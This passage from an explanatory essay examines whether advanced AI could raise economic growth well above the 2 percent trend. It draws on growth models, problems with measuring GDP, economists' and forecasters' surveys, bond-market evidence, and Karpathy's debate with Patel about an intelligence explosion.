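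Opposition to data centers could still grow. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised a moratorium when she takes office. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Halts in a few states mostly move construction elsewhere. Restrictions would have to cover most of the country and last for decades to hold national growth at 2 percent, and they would have to cover every large economy to hold world growth there.

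### Demand for human work

People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. They may also want a human carer for an elderly parent, or a human judge whom they can hold responsible for a verdict. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that machines can already pour coffee, but baristas in Washington, DC, still earn about $17 an hour plus tips. It says this is because people with high incomes are willing to pay for human service.

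Such preferences slow growth through Baumol's cost disease, but only if the elasticity of substitution between human services and everything else is below 1. Suppose human services start at 10 percent of spending and their supply stays fixed, while the supply of everything else grows 20 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth slows as follows.

| Year | Share of spending on human services | Growth per year |
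|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| 12 | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| 24 | 90 percent | 2 percent |

Growth returns to 2 percent only after output has risen to nine times its starting level. It would be 2 percent from the start only if people already spent 90 percent of their income on human services. The slowdown would come later if workers replaced by machines became carers and performers, because that would increase the supply of human services.

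Erdil and Besiroglu think people would insist on human work for only 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks, and they prefer an elasticity of about 0.7. With those numbers, output could rise more than a thousandfold before human services held it back. They also point out that AI systems might become customers if the law allowed them to own property, and might not care whether humans made what they bought.

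People might also run out of things they want. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that even a rich car collector has only 24 hours a day to drive. Besiroglu replies in the interview with Patel that average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, while some people gladly spend millions. U.S. output is higher, at around $94,000 per person, but would still take about 25 years to reach $1 million at 10 percent growth. New products could keep demand rising after that, as they did during the Industrial Revolution. The foundation expects AI to speed up growth for a while, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that growth could stay at 30 percent.

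### Checking the machines' work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats the need for human verification as the limit on growth. Verification could keep people necessary even if no law or customer required them. The paper argues that AI first became popular for conversation, images and short pieces of code because a person can judge these in seconds. Checking a long, high-stakes project takes far longer.

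Suppose a person needs ten hours to write a report but one hour to check a report written by a machine. If people switch from writing to checking, they can produce ten times as many reports. If the switch takes 20 years, output grows 12 percent a year. Afterward, output grows only as fast as people get better at checking, which could easily be 2 percent a year or less. Checking would hold growth to 2 percent during those 20 years only if it took nearly seven hours per report.

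Checking could also become scarcer, because experts learn to recognize mistakes partly by doing routine work when they are young. If machines take over entry-level jobs, fewer people will become good checkers. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that human supervision could plausibly prevent explosive growth if a quarter of all tasks needed it and tasks were poor substitutes for one another.

But companies may not wait for the checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that they can profit from using unverified AI while other people bear much of the risk. Measured output would then grow quickly while hidden errors accumulated. A shortage of checkers would hold down GDP only if companies, insurers or courts insisted on checking, and whether they do depends partly on liability law.

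Machines can already check some work, by running tests on a program or verifying each step of a formal mathematical proof. For other work, one AI system could review another's output. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of errors get past both, but 10 percent do if both miss the same ones. According to the paper, AI systems are likely to share many blind spots.

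People could measure how many errors AI reviewers miss by inspecting a random sample of the work, as factories do with their products. Once the samples showed that the reviewers missed few, one person could oversee far more output. Sampling works best for mistakes that are common and quick to appear, and badly for a rare flaw in a bridge design or a drug side effect that takes ten years to develop.

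## Could living standards soar while measured GDP grows 2 percent?

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections, unlike the others, is about measurement. If statistics missed the growth, AI could transform people's lives while measured GDP kept rising 2 percent a year. How plausible this is depends on how statisticians combine millions of different products into one number.

### How statisticians calculate growth

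Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, imagines an economy that produces 10 percent more computers every year and a constant number of oranges. Its growth must be somewhere between 0 and 10 percent. Statisticians settle on a figure by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending:

growth of real GDP ≈ sum of (share of spending × growth of quantity)

If people spend half their income on each product, the economy grows about 5 percent a year.

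Shares change as prices change, so statisticians update the weights every year and compound the yearly growth rates, a method called chain weighting. BEA's *Chain-type indexes* explains that each year's figure uses weights from two adjacent years. In the example, growth is 5.0 percent at last year's prices and 4.8 percent at this year's, and the official formula gives their geometric average, 4.9 percent.

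Until 1996, the BEA valued all output at the prices of a single base year. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan 2000) shows how much the choice of base year affected measured US growth in 1998.

| Prices used | Growth of US real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5 percent |
| 1990 | 6.5 percent |
| 1980 | 18.8 percent |
| 1970 | 37.4 percent |

Measured at 1970 prices, the American economy grew faster in 1998 than the usual threshold for explosive growth, because each new computer was counted at its much higher 1970 price. But as Whelan points out, nobody would have bought so many computers at those prices. With chain weighting, growth that year was just under 4 percent.

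Under chain weighting, a product whose price collapses loses most of its influence on GDP. If a service makes up 2 percent of spending, doubling its quantity adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth (0.02 × ln 2). If falling prices then cut its share to 0.5 percent, another doubling adds only 0.35 points. At that share, the quantity would have to rise more than sevenfold in a year to add a full point.

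### The small share of computing

Information technology has followed this pattern. In a chart on Jones's slides, its share of US value added stays between about 3 and 4.5 percent from 1985 to 2025, despite vast gains in computing.

Suppose computing power doubled every two years for 40 years while its share of GDP stayed at 3 percent. The economy would end up with about a million times as much computing. This would add roughly 1 percentage point a year to growth and leave GDP about 50 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Computing would therefore show up in GDP, contributing half of the 2 percent trend, but it couldn't make growth explode.

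Jones thinks AI's share could also stay small if its price falls faster than its use grows. The resulting low weight accurately reflects how little people will pay for slightly more of something they already have plenty of. But it doesn't measure how much worse off they would be without any of it.

### What GDP leaves out

A free service has a price of zero, so people's use of it doesn't directly add to GDP. If a free AI assistant answers a medical question that would once have required a paid visit, measured output can even fall.

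In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues try to fill this gap by measuring how much people benefit from a product instead of what they pay for it. They offer people money to give the product up, and they carry out some of the choices so that participants have a reason to answer honestly. They valued Facebook and smartphone cameras this way. An earlier draft, from 2019, estimated that counting Facebook would add between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

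A related problem is that GDP misses some of the benefit of new products. Suppose a drug goes on sale for $200, a million people buy it, and the buyer who values it most would have paid $1,000. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises from $200 to $1,000, the drug is worth $400 million more to buyers than they pay for it. GDP includes the $200 million they spend but not the $400 million, because the drug had no price the year before. To count that benefit, Brynjolfsson (2025) describes estimating the lowest price at which nobody would have bought a new product and treating its launch as a fall from that price.

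Quality is hard to measure even when a product has a price. Statisticians measure the output of public schools largely by what the schools cost, so an AI tutor that helped children learn twice as much would barely change measured output. Medicine has the same problem if its price index tracks the cost of a treatment rather than how many patients recover. The choice of price index could also matter a lot for AI itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue equals about 0.4 percent of GDP. If all of that were final spending, and statisticians judged that customers got ten times as much AI per dollar as a year earlier, AI would add about 0.9 points to growth. If they missed the improvement, AI would add to growth only through any rise in revenue.

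GDP also excludes most unpaid work at home. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) repeats the old example of a man who marries his maid, after which her work no longer counts toward GDP. Similarly, GDP would include a household robot when a family bought it, but not the meals it cooked afterward. Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) cites a measure proposed by Hulten and Nakamura that includes this kind of home production.

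Living standards could rise faster than GDP if people took some of the gains as leisure. If output per hour grew 5 percent a year and people cut their hours by 3 percent a year, GDP would grow about 2 percent a year. After 20 years, a 40-hour week would have shrunk to about 22 hours. Shorter hours could no longer hold down GDP growth once machines did all the work, because people could then stop working without reducing output.

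These omissions can change how countries compare. Jones reports that France's GDP per person is about two thirds of the American level. But French people work less, live about two and a half years longer and have more equal incomes. In a broader measure of welfare that Jones helped develop, each of these differences adds roughly 10 percentage points to France's score, bringing it to about 95 percent of the American level. Across all countries, though, the broader measure has a correlation of 0.95 with GDP per person, so GDP is usually a good guide to which countries are better off.

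### How a new product can lower growth

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that GDP can mislead even if statisticians measure everything correctly. In his example, an economy produces only food, and output grows 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1 percent a year. People can eat only so much, so they gradually spend more of their income on music. Measured growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent, although everyone has as much food as before and music as well.

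This resembles Baumol's cost disease, except that the slow-growing product is new and its invention makes people better off. If the quartets later disappeared, people would be as well off as if the quartets had never been invented, but measured GDP would be permanently lower. Trammell traces the problem to people buying different things as they get richer. It couldn't happen if everyone divided their spending the same way at any income.

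In a more extreme model, every product eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already are. By then people have moved all their spending on it to newer products that are still scarce. GDP growth stays constant forever, even though the supply of one product after another explodes. Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady since birth rates fell.

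Going back to fixed prices wouldn't solve this. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at last year's prices would soar, but as Trammell observes, people's lives would change little.

For new products to keep growth low after AI automates everything, they would have to be valuable, and their output would have to grow slowly. Trammell gives two reasons why this might happen. Researchers would have to spread their efforts over more products, and a new product is usually expensive at first because producers are still learning how to make it. But output of some new products, such as computer chips, has grown much faster than output of old ones. The argument also gives no reason to expect 2 percent in particular. In the model where every product becomes free, the constant growth rate is 400 percent.

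### Measuring living standards by the value of a life

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes a way to measure living standards without listing every product. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the choices people make between money and safety. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,370 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, together they receive $13.7 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million as the value of a statistical life.

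People should demand more money for such a risk if their lives are better, whether because of new products, better health or greater freedom. But they also demand more if an extra dollar means less to them. The interest rate helps separate these two effects. Someone who prefers having money now, but saves anyway at a high interest rate, must expect an extra dollar to matter less in the future. This gives

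growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew 6.0 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Trammell and Jones assume that people discount the future by 1 percent a year, and they use an average interest rate of 4.7 percent. By this calculation, lifetime well-being grew 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Another way of estimating the value of a life gives a fivefold rise. The usual method, which converts consumption into well-being with a fixed formula, gives only a doubling.

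The result depends heavily on the interest rate used. Trammell and Jones find that if the correct rate is 4 points above the rate on short-term government debt, instead of the 1 point they assume, well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in their main estimate, well-being fell by 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024, when people gained personal computers, the internet and smartphones. Either the method is too noisy to detect those gains, or the gains were smaller than they seem. Either way, the result is not good evidence that digital technology has already produced a boom that GDP missed.

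### Could missing benefits explain 2 percent growth?

Economists have already looked for a hidden boom in the United States, where productivity growth slowed after 2004. Some commentators suggested that statisticians were missing the benefits of free digital services. Syverson examined this idea in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, annual output would have been at least $3 trillion higher by 2015, or more than $9,000 per American. Published estimates of the unmeasured benefits of internet services fell far short of that. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology.

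Measurement error can explain a slowdown in GDP growth only if the error gets worse. GDP also left out much of the benefit of earlier inventions such as antibiotics, so a better measure would raise past growth as well. For the same reason, AI could cause a hidden acceleration only if the benefits left out of GDP grew much faster than they did in the past.

Free AI services alone are unlikely to make living standards soar. If 200 million Americans each valued a free assistant at $100 a month, the total would be $240 billion a year, or about 0.75 percent of GDP. If that value built up over three years, counting it in GDP would add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth in those years.

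Measured GDP per person is about $94,000 today. If it grew 2 percent a year while living standards rose 10 percent a year, unmeasured benefits would have to be worth an additional $129,000 a year to each person after ten years, which is more than measured GDP per person would be by then.

Better health is the most plausible source of benefits on that scale. Jones thinks that longer lives could matter much more than higher consumption if AI helped cure cancer and heart disease. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year. At $13.7 million per life, halving that risk would be worth about $62,000 a year to each person. This figure is rough, because the value per life comes from studies of small risks to workers and most deaths occur at older ages. Still, it suggests that major medical advances could greatly improve people's lives without much effect on GDP, especially if the new treatments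 were cheap.

A boom in physical production would be much more likely to show up in measured GDP. Factories, houses and robots all count as investment when someone builds them. If investment stayed at 20 percent of spending and its quantity grew 30 percent a year, it would add about 5 points to growth. Even if nothing else grew, investment's share of spending would have to fall below 8 percent to keep total growth at 2 percent. That could happen if robots became as cheap as computing has, but people would then spend their money on other things, and growth would stay at 2 percent only if machines couldn't quickly increase the supply of those things.

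Trammell takes this possibility seriously but doesn't consider it the most likely outcome. His central guess is that if AI automates everything, growth will peak at millions of times today's rate, an estimate based partly on octopuses that can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. He also sees about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen tenfold. Overall, he sees about a one-half chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. That includes growth rates as high as 20 percent or more, so it is far from an even chance of 2 percent growth.

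### A slow economy or a slow statistic

A forecast of 2 percent growth can mean that the economy will change little, or that it will change a lot while measured GDP growth stays about the same. Acemoglu's low forecast has the first meaning, since he expects AI to make only a small share of work cheaper. Jones describes the second possibility when he says that the internet changed the world profoundly but is hard to see in the 2 percent trend line. Karpathy's view, which combines an intelligence explosion with 2 percent growth, is closer to Jones's remark than to Acemoglu's forecast.

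Erdil and Besiroglu also forecast measured GDP growth, so they would be wrong if AI cured most diseases but GDP grew 2 percent a year. Trammell suggests tracking several measures instead of one, such as energy use to show how fast people are using up natural resources and an improved version of the value-of-life measure to show how well off they are.

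## What do economists, AI experts and financial markets expect?

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on measured growth expect it to add less than one percentage point a year. Many of their estimates use the same short formula, but the results differ by a factor of ten because economists put different numbers into it.

### Adding up the savings from each task

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

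gain in TFP ≈ affected tasks' share of all costs × percentage saved on those tasks

Suppose answering customers' questions makes up 5 percent of an economy's costs, and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper. The economy saves 1 percent of its costs, so the same workers and equipment can produce about 1 percent more. This calculation works best for small changes, because large ones alter how much people spend on each task.

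Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, applies this to the next ten years using four inputs. Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) keeps his formula but changes three of the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 19.9 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of those where using AI pays | 23 percent | 50 percent |
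| Saving on labor in those tasks | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| Labor's share of their costs | 57 percent | 57 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7 percent | 6.8 percent |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu estimates that AI will change 4.6 percent of tasks and cut their costs by about 15 percent. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he then lowered the ten-year gain to less than 0.55 percent in his first draft, because some of the remaining tasks will be harder for AI to learn.

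Aghion and Bunel's largest change is to raise the share of tasks AI could affect from 19.9 percent to 60 percent. The lower figure comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up, and the higher one from a study of the abilities that jobs require. Acemoglu's second input, 23 percent, is the share of computer-vision tasks where replacing people was cost-effective at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel raise it to 50 percent because computing costs have been falling about 22 percent a year. Acemoglu's 27 percent saving is the average of a 40 percent gain for analysts and a 14 percent gain for customer service workers in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel add a study of programmers, who gained 56 percent, and replace the 14 percent with the 25 percent that the customer service workers reached later.

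With other published inputs, the formula gives between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year. They also make estimates without the formula, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the rise in productivity growth that computers brought to the United States, and 1.3 points if it matched the rise that electricity brought to Europe.

Both forecasts date from 2024 and rely on studies of AI systems much weaker than today's. Later evidence suggests that Acemoglu's inputs were too low. If users of generative AI turned all the time they report saving into extra output, the gain would already be about three times his forecast for the whole decade. Executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, which is closer to Aghion and Bunel's pace than to Acemoglu's, though most of the executives' firms had seen no effect yet. National statistics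 can't show which forecast is right, because after two years the two differ by only about 1.2 percent of TFP, and TFP growth varies by that much for many other reasons.

Newer estimates still differ. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) add up projections for 65 American industries and find a contribution of up to 0.9 percentage points a year over the next decade.

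All these numbers describe AI that makes existing work cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channels, such as AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. The formula can't produce explosive growth with any inputs, because it doesn't let machines multiply or make discoveries. Even if AI removed every labor cost from every task, the gain would be 57 percent, or about 4.6 percent a year for ten years.

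### What 560 people forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked directly for growth forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Participants spent eight hours on the survey on average. They gave odds for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

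| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists' average odds |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Assists people. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. | 39 percent |
| Moderate | Collaborates with people. It handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. | 47 percent |
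| Rapid | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. | 14 percent |

An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI *can* do, so participants were free to assume that firms would be slow to use it.

The economists' median forecast, taking all scenarios together, is that GDP will grow 2.5 percent a year, both in the five years to 2030 and in the five years to 2050. The next table shows each group's forecasts for the later period. The last column gives the typical participant's range, with a 10 percent chance that growth falls below it and a 10 percent chance that growth rises above it.

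| Group | All scenarios | Rapid scenario | Range in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.0–7.0 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.0–7.0 percent |
| General public | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 2.5–7.1 percent |
| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.3–9.3 percent |

The paper's abstract summarizes the experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario as "around 4%".

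These figures are for total GDP. If population grows half a percent a year, growth of 2.5 percent means 2 percent per person, so the typical economist in the survey forecasts that the old trend will continue. That forecast still implies a sizable contribution from AI, because two official long-run projections that Karger and colleagues use for comparison put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3 and 1.6 percent, about a percentage point lower.

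Even in the rapid scenario, GDP per person would grow only about 3 percent a year. The economists expect TFP to grow 2.5 percent a year by 2050 in that scenario, which is below the threshold in the strictest definition of transformative AI. They also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent. Output per hour would therefore grow faster than GDP, at 4 percent a year.

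The economists' most common reason for expecting so little was that earlier technologies took decades to spread. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that some doubt a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. The participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs.

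About 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists were from the survey's group of especially well-known economists. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward them. AI has improved a lot since the survey closed, but that may not matter much for the growth forecasts. A separate panel in February 2026 gave higher odds to the rapid scenario but made almost the same economic forecasts.

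### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79 percent |
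| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16 percent |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5 percent |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3 percent |

In the survey, disagreement about AI's economic effects was about fifty times as large as disagreement about how fast AI will advance. Karpathy's views, which are not included in the survey's results, show the same pattern. He expects the same AI progress as most fast-growth forecasters, but not the same GDP growth.

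The size of this gap partly reflects how little the economists expect growth to differ between scenarios. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 10 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent, and both expect growth of 3.3 percent in that scenario and 2.4 percent otherwise. Their overall forecasts differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If both instead expected 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario, their forecasts would differ by nearly 3 points. The finding is good evidence about these economists, but disagreement about how fast AI will progress would matter far more in a group that expected rapid progress to cause explosive growth.

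The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economic effects. That probably accounts for only a percent or two of the variation, because the economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios are close, at 2.0 and 2.6 percent. A harder problem is that two people could imagine quite different machines when reading the description of the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, based on the participants' written explanations.

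### What interest rates reveal

Forecasters in a survey lose nothing if they are wrong about growth, whereas bond investors can lose a lot of money. Interest rates may therefore be a better guide to what people really expect. A standard formula connects them to growth:

r = ρ + θ × g

- *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting inflation.
- ρ (rho) measures people's impatience.
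- *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person.
- θ (theta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

Suppose ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, so an extra dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. If everyone expects consumption to grow 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If they expect 30 percent growth, they would rather borrow against their future income than save, and the rate has to rise to 31 percent before anyone will lend.

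Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that fear of human extinction would raise interest rates too, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. They argue that share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them.

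When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since, and in 2025 the US government paid roughly 2.5 percent above inflation to borrow for 30 years. With the values in the example, that rate corresponds to expected growth of about 1.5 percent a year.

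Some evidence suggests that the formula works. Chow and colleagues measure real interest rates directly, using the yields on government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates were followed by faster GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the oldest data start in 1985, so no country has had two separate 20-year periods yet. In surveys covering 89 countries, Chow and colleagues also find that rates tend to be higher when professional forecasters expect faster growth.

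Low rates are still compatible with a real chance of explosive growth. Suppose investors were certain that growth would be 2 percent a year for 20 years and then 30 percent for ten. By the formula, the 30-year real rate would average about 12 percent. If they gave this even odds and otherwise expected 2 percent growth throughout, the rate would be about 5 percent. If they gave it a 10 percent chance, the rate would be 3.3 percent, compared with 3 percent if they were certain that growth would stay at 2 percent. The 10 percent chance adds so little because a bond is most valuable to people if they stay relatively poor, so its price depends mostly on that outcome. Rates near 2.5 percent are therefore evidence against a confident expectation of explosive growth within 30 years, but hardly any evidence against a 10 percent chance of it.

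### Why yields fall when AI improves

A more direct test is how bond yields react to news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term yields fell in the days around the release of major AI models and stayed lower for weeks. For the releases in 2023 and 2024, the typical fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point, according to *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*.

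By the simple formula, investors had either lowered their growth forecasts or become less worried about extreme outcomes such as extinction. Disappointment with the new models could explain this, but the revised version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi (2026), covers 30 releases up to December 2025 and finds the declines concentrated around those that counted as good news about AI progress in a crowdsourced forecast. The paper suggests that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously.

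Good news about AI could lower yields if it made people less certain about their own futures. An accountant who thinks that AI might double her income or eliminate her job has a reason to save more, and she may well put the money in safe government bonds. Chow and colleagues include this effect in a longer version of the formula, where more uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent. Maresca warns against treating long-term bond yields as a sign of what markets expect from AI. In an earlier model, though, Maresca (2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could push rates up well before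 any breakthrough. Given these opposite results, theory has not settled whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates.

*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the investment company PIMCO, suggests that AI could lower government bond yields even if growth rose, by improving expectations for public finances. If new products kept an extra dollar valuable to people however rich they became, as in Trammell's example of the string quartet, faster growth would not give them a reason to save less, so interest rates would not rise.

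Or markets could be wrong. An investor who bet against 30-year bonds in 2023 because of AI might have to wait many years to be proved right, and few funds can afford to lose money for that long. A mistake about the distant future can therefore persist more easily in bond prices than one about next year's profits.

### Forecasts of growth above 5 percent

Some researchers expect growth far above the medians in the survey, at least under certain conditions.

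| Forecaster | Growth per year | Conditions or odds |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 30 percent | Could arrive by the end of this decade |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30 percent | By 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 30 percent | About even odds this century |
| Davidson | 30 percent | More than a one-third chance if robots can do all human work |
| Besiroglu | About 20 percent for a decade | 65 percent chance if AI can do most or all human tasks |
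| Korinek | Over 18 percent | Possible in a model of the economy after AGI |

Only the first two rows include a date within the next 15 years. Most of the others describe what would happen *if* machines could do nearly all work, so they are easier to reconcile with slow growth in the near future.

The growth models are harder to reconcile with the survey's rapid scenario, where machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030 and economists expect growth of only 3.5 percent 20 years later. Part of the gap may come from the word "most", since the remaining tasks could hold growth down. The scenario also only requires AI to be as cheap as people, which is not cheap enough for fast growth. But the machines would probably get cheaper between 2030 and 2050, so many of the economists must also expect obstacles that the models leave out.

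Economists have sometimes sounded more optimistic. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 64 percent of a panel of European economists said AI would raise global growth to 4–6 percent over the next decade. Many added in comments that they expected a smaller increase, and the only other common answer was no change. Some may have picked the higher range because no option described a small rise.

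### How good are these forecasters?

Economists who extended the American trend have usually been right, but that says little about how well they would predict a break in it.

AI researchers seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In surveys published in 2018 and 2022, their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was around 2060. Karger and colleagues cite a newer survey of 2,778 researchers in which the median was 2047. But some prominent AI researchers have overestimated AI's economic effects, as Hinton did with radiologists. In 2025, Amodei warned of unemployment reaching 10 to 20 percent by about 2030, a forecast that will be easy to check by then.

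Superforecasters have the best documented record of any group in the survey, but they earned it mostly on geopolitical questions that were resolved fairly soon. Nobody has scored their forecasts of economic growth 25 years ahead.

The survey's forecasts for 2030 will allow the first direct comparison between the groups. It will be a weak test, because all four groups' median forecasts for GDP growth over the five years lie between 2.4 and 2.5 percent a year. So far GDP has grown slightly more slowly than the 2.5 percent that the median economist expects.

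## Can an intelligence explosion and 2 percent growth both happen?

Karpathy made both forecasts in October 2025, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars. He and Patel argued about growth for around ten minutes without agreeing.

### Karpathy and Patel

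Patel asked whether a million copies of Karpathy working at once would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, but called it "business as usual", because he thinks the world has been in an intelligence explosion for decades. He sees it as part of one long, smooth process of automation. Machines took over physical work in the Industrial Revolution. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, took over part of programming. Engineers now use search engines and AI assistants to build the next AI systems.

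Karpathy once expected to find AI in the GDP figures, but then he looked for computers and mobile phones and couldn't find those either. The first iPhone didn't have an App Store, and it gained features and users so gradually that their effects blended into the same growth curve. He expects AI to spread the same way. When Patel asked whether AI would keep the economy on its 2 percent path, as the internet had, Karpathy said yes.

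Patel expects growth to rise sharply because AGI would be labor itself, not just a tool for workers. Company founders say they need more talented people, and AGI could supply billions of them. He compares these AI workers to skilled immigrants, such as an experienced engineer who can find a job or start a company without anyone planning how she will fit into the economy.

Karpathy answered that computing was labor too. Computers eliminated many information-processing jobs, and growth stayed the same. This is true, but a bookkeeper who lost her job to a computer could move to work the computer couldn't do. Patel considers AGI different because it could do her next job too.

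Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* estimates that 10 million AI workers as capable as people would raise US GDP by about 4 percent, and 50 million by about 18 percent, if capital and technology stayed the same. By the same formula, adding 5 million workers a year would at first raise annual growth by almost 2 percentage points. Fewer than a billion AI workers could therefore refute the 2 percent forecast, but only if they were as useful as immigrants.

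Karpathy expects real AI systems to do some things and fail at others. He thinks people instead imagine "God in a box", a fully general mind that can take on any problem. He objected that Patel was assuming a sudden jump with no historical precedent. Patel pointed to the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2 to 2 percent a year without any single decisive invention. Karpathy was suspicious of the early data but said he had no strong opinion.

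Patel has the stronger argument here, since income growth before 1820 must have been far below today's rate even if the early figures are poor. But growth rose slowly. If AI raised growth from 2 to 20 percent over 80 years, by the same proportion each year, growth would be only about 2.7 percent after ten years and 3.6 percent after twenty. A second Industrial Revolution could therefore begin without the sudden jump that Karpathy rejects, and its first decade would look much like his forecast.

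Karpathy has since become more impressed by AI. In the interview, he said that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work properly. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Ma's *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (2026) reports that by March 2026 he had not written a line of code in months. In May he joined Anthropic to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training AI, according to Buntz's *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (2026). These events make self-improving AI more plausible, but they concern programming, and Karpathy already expected an intelligence explosion when he forecast 2 percent growth.

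### Three claims that change their meaning

The combined forecast consists of three claims:

- AI becomes able to do any economically valuable task at least as well as people.
- AI improves itself, and its progress speeds up.
- GDP per person keeps growing about 2 percent a year.

These claims conflict only if we also assume that the machines are cheap, that companies can build many of them and put them to work, and that GDP includes the results.

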